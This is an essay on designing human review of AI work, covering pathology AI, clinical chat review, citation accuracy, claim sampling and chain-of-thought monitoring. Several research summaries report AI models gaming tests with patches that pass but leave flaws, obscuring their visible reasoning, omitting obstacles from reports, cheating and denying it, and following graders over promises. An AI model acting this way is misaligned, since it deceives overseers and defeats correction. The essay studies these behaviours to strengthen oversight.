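The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether human review helps or harms patients. Suppose two laboratories each grade 1,000 tumours with an AI that gets 40 wrong, and pathologists in each override it 30 times, a rate of 3%. In the first laboratory, 20 overrides correct a mistake and ten create one, so review reduces the number of wrong grades from 40 to 30. In the second, five correct a mistake and 25 create one, so review increases the number from 40 to 60.

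Someone has to establish the right answer to tell the two apart. Genetic tests, second opinions and recurrences provide it for some cases, mostly unusual or worrying ones. Blind re-examination of a small random sample fills the gap, provided the sample includes cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed. Otherwise the log will never include the errors they share.

If managers use the log to judge pathologists by how often they open the evidence, pathologists will click on it to improve their figures, and managers will no longer be able to tell from the log who actually looks at it. A laboratory can avoid much of this by using the log to change the software and the schedule, and by testing individual skill separately on slides with known answers.

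## Building the same layers for an AI assistant's work

A tool like xPath produces one kind of result from one kind of image. General AI assistants answer questions, write reports and change software, and *agents* also take actions, such as running programs or searching the web. People can review this work in the same layers. Someone states the criteria for acceptable work, the assistant reports on each one, every claim links to evidence the reviewer can open, and someone checks for omissions. People in medicine have already tried much of this on conversations instead of slides.

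### When a doctor reviews an AI's interview

Google's g-AMIE interviews patients about their symptoms by text chat. A second AI component screens each reply to keep out diagnoses and treatment recommendations. A doctor later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) worked with ten doctors to design the review screen described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The screen shows the full transcript on the left, the AI's note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The note has separate parts for what the patient reported, objective facts such as test results, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

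The transcript serves the same purpose as the slide. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could catch that mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. But the transcript can't include answers to questions that g-AMIE never asked. Each test case came with ten warning signs that might be worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all ten, but a list of the ones g-AMIE didn't cover would help the reviewer decide whether any of them mattered.

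The team compared g-AMIE with 20 early-career doctors and with a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who all followed the same rule against giving advice. Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview, and another 19 rated the outcome.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
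|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that avoided giving advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE did the best interviews, but the reviewing doctors added little to them. Their edits improved its diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters thought the final decision was appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 26 of the 60 they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

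Part of this may be a statistical effect, because a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The reviewers also had no training in the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note looks like. Reviewing took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier study. The study doesn't show whether real patients would fare as well, since actors with invented illnesses are easier to interview and the human groups were not used to working this way.

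*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, who chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it, but never needed to. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping is probably below 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases.

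The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had no chance to review either. A live supervisor for every chat is also too expensive for routine use, so the study shows more about the AI's safety under close watch than about a review process a clinic could afford. A larger randomised study is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

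Good drafts don't always save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports and rated them about as good as their own, but saved no significant time because they still had to verify everything.

### What takes the place of the slide

Suppose a school asks an assistant whether to replace its gas boiler with a heat pump. The school will go ahead if the pump pays for itself within ten years. Before the assistant starts, the school sets four criteria:

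- The costs come from written quotes less than three months old.
- The savings estimate uses the school's own energy bills.
- The grant rules are the current ones.
- The report compares at least three suppliers.

The assistant marks each of the four criteria as "met", "not met" or "could not check", and links to the evidence for each mark. Ordinary software then rates the report acceptable only if all four are met. If the assistant wrote the overall verdict itself, it could call the report acceptable even though one quote was a year old.

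The evidence depends on the type of claim.

| Claim | What the reviewer opens | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays 40% of the cost | The passage in the grant rules | Another page may contain an exception |
| The pump pays for itself in nine years | The calculation and its inputs | An input may be wrong |
| The new control program works | A test run | The tests may not cover the fault |
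| The assistant asked five suppliers for quotes | The log of sent messages | The requests may have left out the size of the building |
| The program never runs the boiler and pump together | A machine-checked proof | The theorem may describe a simpler program |

The software that runs the assistant should record the log. An assistant's own account of its work, including its visible reasoning, may be incomplete.

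Each link should support one claim. If a sentence contains three facts and one link, the reviewer can't tell which facts the source is meant to support. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits a medical answer into single facts, then checks each one and traces it to a source.

Checking for omissions is harder in web research than in pathology because the web, unlike a slide, has no clear boundary. If an assistant examines 2,000 invoices and flags 30 as suspicious, a reviewer can check a random sample of the other 1,970 and estimate how many it missed. But the reviewer can't draw a random sample of everything the assistant might have found online about heat pumps. The reviewer could instead write down the main considerations before reading the report, much as a pathologist can record a grade before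 seeing the AI's. For the school, that list might include noise, insulation and the cost of new radiators.

A second option is to look at what the assistant found but didn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced the claims in assistants' answers to the pages behind them. A substantial share of claims rested on pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite, and others had no support in any page it found. The unsupported claims scored lowest for factual accuracy. A review screen could list the uncited pages and mark every claim that no retrieved page supports.

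### Whether citations support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions a reviewer can ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision. A system can do well on one question and badly on another.

Invented sources are becoming a smaller problem in specialised tools. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 citations from an AI tool for doctors and found no confirmed fabrications. They did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims.

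Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup to test this automatically. It put 1,200 medical questions to five language models and compared over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 judged the pairs and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Sources with valid links did not always fully support an answer, even when the model had looked up documents before writing. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported statement. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten statements has about a 60% chance of being fully supported.

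Newer models have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading companies' models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A reviewer who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is true.

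More searching made the citations worse. When the team raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed relevant throughout, so the least reliable reports may be the longest and look the best researched.

Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one that put citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Scores depend heavily on the method. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation covers all the uncited sentences before it in a passage and counted uncertain support as a failure, both of which lower the score. An organisation that wants to know how far to trust an assistant's citations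 should check a sample from its own work.

A conclusion can be wrong even when every citation is accurate. Suppose the school's assistant writes that heat pumps cut schools' energy bills and cites three studies. Two found savings, and the third found them only in well-insulated buildings. A reviewer who opens only the first two will find support for the claim but miss the third study's limit, which matters because this school is poorly insulated.

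In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use the term *smoothing* for drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the sources justify. For each main conclusion, one AI searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for exceptions and contrary results. A third then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The team considers a score of 3 or more materially misleading. The share of conclusions scoring that high was 25% to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research, depending on the set of questions. AI judges make mistakes too, so the exact percentages are uncertain. One of the systems opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

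A review screen could use the search for contrary results to show, beside each main conclusion, the strongest passage for it and the strongest passage against it. The reviewer would then see conflicting findings together, as in the joint analysis of a tumour.

### How often people open the sources

Most people rarely follow links to sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on one of its sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one.

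In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew researchers found that the gap remained after they adjusted for the wording of the search and for differences between people. Wording might otherwise have explained the gap, since summaries tend to appear for certain kinds of search, such as full questions. The 1% figure is weak evidence about careful work, though, because many people search for things that aren't worth checking.

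People click on references more when their task is to judge the answer, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. In the mitosis experiment, pathologists opened the evidence card for a similar share of AI recommendations, 14.54%.

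Doctors seem to behave similarly. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* describes NBC interviews with doctors who use OpenEvidence, the tool in the study of 4,979 citations. Most said they open the sources only when a result is unexpected, so they are likely to miss plausible errors.

The layout can encourage people to look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with an AI's help. Those who had the sources in a sidebar or footer looked at source previews significantly more often than those who had to hover over a citation or expand a list to see them. However, all the groups cited about the same number of sources in their essays, and someone who looks at a preview may still miss an error.

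### Which six of 40 claims to open

Suppose the heat pump report makes 40 claims, two of them wrong, and the reviewer has time to open the evidence for six. If the reviewer picks at random and recognises any wrong claim on opening it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (34/40 × 33/39) = 0.28

The first fraction is the chance that one wrong claim is among the 34 unopened ones, and the second is the chance that the other is too if the first is. The reviewer would have to open 31 of the 40 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong claim.

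Now suppose eight of the claims are used in the payback calculation and the other 32 are background, such as the history of heat pumps. The reviewer opens six of the eight.

| Where the two wrong claims are | Chance of finding at least one: six at random | Chance of finding at least one: six of the important eight |
|---|---|---|
| Both among the important eight | 28% | 96% |
| One among the eight, one in the background | 28% | 75% |
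| Both in the background | 28% | 0% |

If errors are equally likely anywhere in the report, ranking the claims leaves the overall chance of finding one at 28% but changes which errors the reviewer finds. The chance of opening any particular important claim rises from 15% to 75%, while the chance of opening a background claim falls to zero.

That is usually a good trade. Suppose an error in an important claim does ten times as much harm as one in a background claim. Checking six claims at random would prevent 15% of the expected harm, and checking six important ones would prevent 54%.

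The ranking should not depend only on the assistant's opinion of what matters. Software can change each input to the calculation and check whether the answer changes. If the pump costs $90,000 after the grant and saves $10,000 a year, it pays for itself in nine years. If it saves less than $9,000 a year, it takes more than ten years and the school should keep its boiler. The saving therefore goes to the top of the list, just as a fourth mitosis does when a tumour is on the border of grade 2.

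Ranking works less well when the report leaves out something important, or when a background claim matters for a reason nobody foresaw. A few random checks in each report help with the second problem. Two per report would give 100 checks over 50 reports, enough to estimate how reliable the background claims are. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations with an AI coach, also recommends planning which messages to review, because reviewing every message would exhaust the clinicians and an ad hoc choice would probably miss important failures.

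### Proofs, tests and reports of software flaws

Some kinds of work take far less effort to check than others, and a formal proof is among the easiest. Its author writes it in a machine-readable language, such as the widely used Lean, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before. A reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is, or trust whoever produced it.

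The reviewer does have to read the theorem and its definitions. If a school wants proof that its heating program never overspends, an assistant might state this as "budget minus spending is never less than zero" and prove it. But in Lean, the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the assistant used natural numbers for the budget and the spending, the theorem is true no matter how much the program spends. The checker would rightly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show whether the program stays within budget. A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, or it can rest on an extra assumption that nobody has proved. Lean can list the basic assumptions behind a proof, but a person has to judge whether the theorem means what the school intended.

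A test run is also easy to repeat, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to test. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six serious security flaws under various conditions. Few of the repairs were complete. The models often added code that passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. A reviewer who saw only the passing tests would have approved some of these repairs. Tests that the assistant has never seen give stronger evidence, because it can't write code just to pass them.

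Reports of software flaws fall in between. An expert can check each one by trying to trigger the flaw, but this takes time, and reports may arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to search for flaws in important software, and the company keeps a public ledger of some of the results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Patrick Garrity's analysis of the figures for 2 November. Garrity works at the security firm VulnCheck.

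| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Waiting to be reported | 193 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The first delay is in checking the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but could review only about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the AI found nothing more.

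The second delay is in fixing the flaws. Only 15 more findings were marked as fixed between early September and early November. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws would take more than 50 years. However, Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, and argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures.

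Anthropic has begun to send unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the work of checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws. If each report takes two hours to check, the 19 false ones would take 38 hours, about a working week. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true. One project's results can't disprove that figure, which may also cover a different set of reports, but curl's maintainers have to plan for the reports they receive.

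Doctors have raised the same objection to reviewing AI. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that relying on clinicians to catch an AI's errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. When an AI reports software flaws, its developer could first remove duplicates, rank the findings by severity and attach a short program that triggers each flaw. A maintainer could then confirm many of the real flaws in minutes. The developer could also limit the number of reports to what the maintainers can handle, so that a serious flaw doesn't wait behind hundreds of trivial ones.

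## Where the design fails when an assistant's reasoning cannot be fully traced

Nobody can fully trace how a capable assistant reaches a conclusion, but nobody could trace xPath's mitosis detector either. Even its saliency maps sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the image. Pathologists could still review its findings, because tumour grading largely meets four conditions:

- Doctors have agreed on a guideline that turns findings into a grade.
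- The evidence exists apart from the AI, since the tissue was on the slide before the software ran.
- The reviewer is able to judge that evidence.
- Nobody trained the software to win the reviewer's approval.

When all four hold, it matters little why the network flagged a cell, because the pathologist can look at the cell and decide. xPath also leaves few choices to the network, because the software searches all the tissue in the same fixed way. But an assistant decides which pages to open, when to stop searching and what to put in its report, and a bad decision at any of those points may not be visible in the finished work.

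An assistant's tasks differ widely in how fully they meet these conditions. The table compares tumour grading with two such tasks, the school's heat pump report and a choice between two research proposals.

| Condition | Tumour grade in xPath | Heat pump report | Choice between research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed guideline | WHO rule, disputed in places | The school's own four criteria | None |
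| Evidence apart from the AI | The whole slide | Quotes and bills, plus web pages the assistant picked | Little, because nobody has done the research yet |
| Reviewer able to judge it | Yes for mitoses, less so for nucleoli | Yes for prices, less so for engineering | Experts often disagree |
| No training for approval | Yes | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant |

### When there is no agreed standard

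The school could write its own criteria because it knew what it wanted from a heat pump. Many of the questions people most want to give an assistant have no such criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one of them by asking models which of two AI safety proposals is better, then comparing their answers with experts' labels for 92 pairs. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

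With only 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 matches. Tossing a coin for each pair would match at least that many about 4% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when the model was the best of several tested. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all.

Suppose a reviewer who matches the labels 77% of the time gets advice from a model that matches them 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewer is right about 83% of the time when the two agree and about 69% of the time when they disagree. The model's advice is therefore never a good enough reason to change the answer, though the reviewer could use it to decide which pairs to recheck.

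Review can be useful even when reviewers disagree. Pathologists often disagree about borderline meningiomas, but they can find out where they differ, for example over the nucleoli, and then re-examine the tissue or order another stain or a genetic test. Two experts who disagree about a research proposal may differ over how likely the method is to work or how much it would matter if it did. They may also differ over how to weigh one against the other, which no test can settle.

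Splitting the judgement into criteria can even make matters worse. An assistant could score each proposal for originality, feasibility and importance and add up the scores. The total would look like a Nottingham grade for breast cancer, but its formula would be improvised, whereas pathologists agreed on the Nottingham criteria and how to add them. A reviewer might debate whether a proposal deserves 2 or 3 for feasibility without asking whether feasibility should count as much as importance.

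An agreed standard doesn't help a reviewer who can't apply it, as with small cells in the xPath study. The school's finance manager may have the same problem with a heat-loss calculation. She can check the arithmetic but not whether the formula suits a building with a glass-roofed hall. The school could hire a heating engineer to check the formula, but that might cost as much as asking the engineer in the first place.

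### Why visible reasoning is not a slide

When the work itself is hard to check, a reviewer might read the assistant's *visible reasoning*, the text an AI model writes while working towards an answer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that reading this text reveals misbehaviour better in practical settings than watching the model's actions alone, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

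However, a slide exists before the AI examines it, and the AI can't alter it. An assistant writes its own visible reasoning, which may leave out things that shaped the answer. Whether it leaves something out depends partly on whether it needs to write it down. In tests of eleven models, Dhoot found that they readily followed simple hints about the answer, even incorrect ones. When using a hint took real computation, the models had to write out the steps. A reviewer is therefore more likely to see a long calculation than a simple bias, such as a preference for the first supplier on a list.

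Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, measured this with maths problems. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and ability at maths may not carry over to other work. If it does, a model could now settle a question like the heat pump's payback time without writing down any steps.

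The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when explicitly instructed, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

The decline was partly expected. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that some of the properties were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

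OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates the causes by tracking how well models can solve problems without visible reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models got better at the first as they got better at predicting text in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. Some changes to their architecture also improved it. The second ability could improve through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, or through training on text written by other models. The two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect visible reasoning to become less useful as models grow more capable.

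An earlier, more reassuring study by OpenAI found that models were surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning, and got worse at it with more post-training and more time to think. The newer result suggests that the kind of post-training matters, so developers can't assume that more of it will keep the reasoning informative.

A training run at Google shows how easily a developer can damage a model's visible reasoning by accident. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses this small run, which was separate from any released model. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good score without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

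| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

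That policy may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple environments where researchers penalised only a model's final output. When they penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, its reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too. If the same happens in realistic settings, a company that trains an assistant on reviewers' ratings of its reports could make the assistant's reasoning less informative without ever scoring that reasoning.

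Developers may also not know how much control a model has over its visible reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this control. Nobody noticed when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

The written reasoning still has some value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends using it alongside other safety methods, and the UK institute finds that those methods can't yet fully replace it. Reviewers should use the reasoning to find problems to investigate. If the assistant writes that it could not open the school's energy bills and guessed the figures, the reviewer should follow that up. If it mentions no problem, the reviewer has learned much less. xPath's evidence list has a similar limit, but a pathologist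 can go back to the rest of the slide.

### When an assistant selects the evidence

Evidence can mislead even if every piece of it is genuine. Suppose the school's assistant receives five quotes and reports the three cheapest, which bring the payback time down to nine years. The links work, the prices are right and the report meets the criterion of comparing three suppliers. The reviewer has no reason to suspect that the other two quotes were higher because they included new radiators.

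Statistics meant for random checks also mislead when the assistant chooses which results to show. If an assistant runs 100 tests of a heating program and ten fail, it could show the reviewer only the 90 that passed. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below about 3%, although 10% of the tests failed. The rule works only when the sample is random or complete.

xPath selects evidence too, but by a fixed procedure that takes no account of what will please the pathologist. A language model may learn to do otherwise. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores each attempt. If the grader rewards reports that look complete, training strengthens whatever makes them look complete, which may or may not be the same as doing the work.

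It is hard to tell whether a model has learned to do what the developer wants or what the grader rewards, because both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model had learned only to do what the developer wanted, a grader that rewarded finishing would not lead it to break the promise.

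The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long training run, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar rise for harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model's preference between users and developers, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders specifically, not just more obedient to anyone described in the documents.

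The result has limits. These versions of o3 had not had the safety training that a released model gets, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The researchers had also taught the models false facts about the grader, which is unusual. But they argue that standard safety training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its graders will reward will score well during that training too.

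They count a monitor that checks a model during use as a kind of grader. The same reasoning applies to a human reviewer, especially if the reviewer's approvals later become training data. A high approval rate might then mean that the work is good or that the assistant has learned which reports people approve, and approval logs can't distinguish the two.

Released models sometimes leave out things a reviewer would want to know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions. A model might leave out an obstacle to win approval, or simply because it writes poor summaries.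 In either case, a reviewer can't tell from the report that the model read only nine of ten files.

Asking the assistant directly is not a reliable remedy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A safer approach is to have ordinary software record every file that failed to open, every test that failed and every quote that arrived, and print that list beside the report, so that the assistant cannot leave any of them out. This works for events that software can recognise, but the list will not show that the assistant misunderstood what the school wanted.

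### Evidence from a separate system

To deal with selective evidence, the school could give a second assistant the question and the criteria, but not the first assistant's conclusion, and ask it to collect its own quotes, grant rules and studies. A reviewer would then compare the two sets of evidence. The closest equivalent in tumour grading is the extra stain that marks dividing cells, which can reveal mitoses that both the AI and the pathologist missed.

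The second system has to do its own search. Searching only the documents that the first assistant cited, as Singha Roy and colleagues did, can show that a conclusion goes further than its sources, but it would miss any better source that the assistant ignored, such as the quotes with the new radiators.

Checking one assistant with another differs from checking a network with a stain because two assistants can err for the same reasons. A stain works by chemistry, so a blurred image or a gap in the network's training has no effect on which cells take it up. Two assistants may have learned from much the same text and use the same search engine. Suppose the first leaves out 20 facts that count against its conclusions. If the second finds 80% of them, four remain hidden, but if it misses half because the same things mislead it, ten remain hidden.

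The overlap between the facts that two assistants miss is likely to depend on why the first left them out. A second system has a good chance of finding facts that the first found but did not report. It will do worse with facts that are hard for any such system to find. The overlap can be large, as it was between the pathologists and the AI in the PulmoFoundation trial. An organisation could measure it by planting known facts and counting those that both assistants miss.

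### AI critics and debate

A critic, an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work, could save a reviewer a great deal of time. In the heat pump report, two of the 40 claims are wrong. If a critic flagged 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, it would flag 1.6 wrong claims and 3.8 right ones on average, so the reviewer would have five or six to open. A reviewer who opened six at random would find 0.3 wrong claims on average.

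That calculation covers only claims that appear in the report. A critic can also suggest what is missing, but the reviewer has to judge whether the omission matters. If developers train the critic on how often reviewers accept its objections, it may learn to raise objections that sound good, which brings back the problem it was meant to solve.

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose what the other leaves out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% with no help. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed whether each quotation was genuine, so the judges had some evidence that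 did not depend on the debaters' honesty. Part of the gain must also come from the judges simply learning something about the story.

Comparing debate with advice from a single AI is a more demanding test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had strong opinions. Their judgements were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. The gain was larger among people with mainstream views (15.2%) than among sceptics (4.7%), whose initial beliefs were furthest from the evidence.

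One-sided argument has worked less well. In the maths experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a model's justification didn't help students judge its answers, whereas outside information helped AI raters. Together these experiments suggest that a second source helps mainly by adding evidence the first left out, although no single experiment compared all these arrangements.

Debate resembles a case conference, where pathologists who disagree about a tumour discuss it before settling on a grade. At a conference, however, everyone can see the slide and ask to look at another part of it. The judges in the story experiment saw only what the debaters quoted. If neither side has a reason to mention a fact, the judge won't hear it. Two assistants arguing over which of two heat pumps to buy may never mention the option of insulating the roof instead. Letting the judge open the sources and ask new questions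 would make a debate more like a conference.

The experiments also used questions with known answers, which were needed to score the judges. A debate might lead more people to agree on a choice like the ones in TASTE, but their agreement would not show that they were right. Majority voting has the same weakness when everyone relies on the same AI.

### Checking what happens afterwards

A reviewer who can't judge the reasoning or the evidence may still be able to judge the result. The school, for example, can compare the assistant's forecast with its first year's energy bills, which don't depend on how persuasive the report was. This is like following patients to see whether their tumours return, or re-examining old smears from women who later developed cancer.

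The school needs to save the forecast and the method of comparison before the pump goes in. Otherwise, people will be tempted to blame a poor result on a cold winter. The school also needs to compare energy use with the outdoor temperature to allow for winters that really are cold.

Many hospitals treat the same disease, so they can pool results from thousands of patients. An assistant's tasks are more varied, and serious failures may be rare. Suppose an organisation gives its assistant 200 similar decisions a year. By the rule of three, it would need 3,000 decisions without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That would take 15 years. The assistant would have been replaced many times by then, and each new version would need its own record.

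Outcomes can also arrive too late or not at all. If the school rejects a good heat pump, it never sees the savings it missed. Similarly, a laboratory never sees which patients had radiotherapy they didn't need, because the treatment appears to have worked whenever a tumour doesn't return. Some outcomes are also easy to produce without doing the job, like the code repairs that passed their tests but left the security flaw in place. Such tasks should be judged by an outcome the assistant cannot influence directly.

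### Giving the assistant smaller tasks

The remaining option is to change the task until it meets the conditions. Instead of asking the assistant whether to buy a heat pump, the school can put all the quotes and bills in one folder and ask it to list the price, date and contents of each. Because the folder contains a fixed set of documents, a reviewer can count them, compare the total with the list and check a random few. Ordinary software can then calculate the payback time, and the school can decide what to do with the answer.

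This is closest to how xPath grades a tumour, where networks handle narrow questions and a fixed rule combines the answers. Utah's pilot with Nolla Health similarly limits the AI to a short list of acne treatments. In both cases, the kinds of mistake the AI can make are known, and the people in charge can say in advance what they will check.

Smaller tasks also reduce the need for visible reasoning. A reviewer can check a price against the quote it came from, so it hardly matters how the assistant read it. An assistant that has to return one row for every document can also much less easily leave out the inconvenient ones.

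The school's case differs from tumour grading in who chooses the criteria. Pathologists spent decades working out which features of a meningioma matter and how to combine them, and they are still revising the rule. The school has to choose its questions alone, in an afternoon, and may never think to ask about insulation. It could ask the assistant to suggest the questions, but then the assistant would again be choosing what the reviewer sees. It would be better to ask a heating engineer, who would need to review only the list of questions instead of the whole report.

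Dividing the work also makes a general assistant less useful, because someone who already knows which 20 facts to collect and how to combine them has done much of the thinking. The loss may be small for routine purchases, since the same list will serve many schools. It may be too great for research, where finding the right question is often most of the work, and people will be tempted to accept answers they can't properly check.
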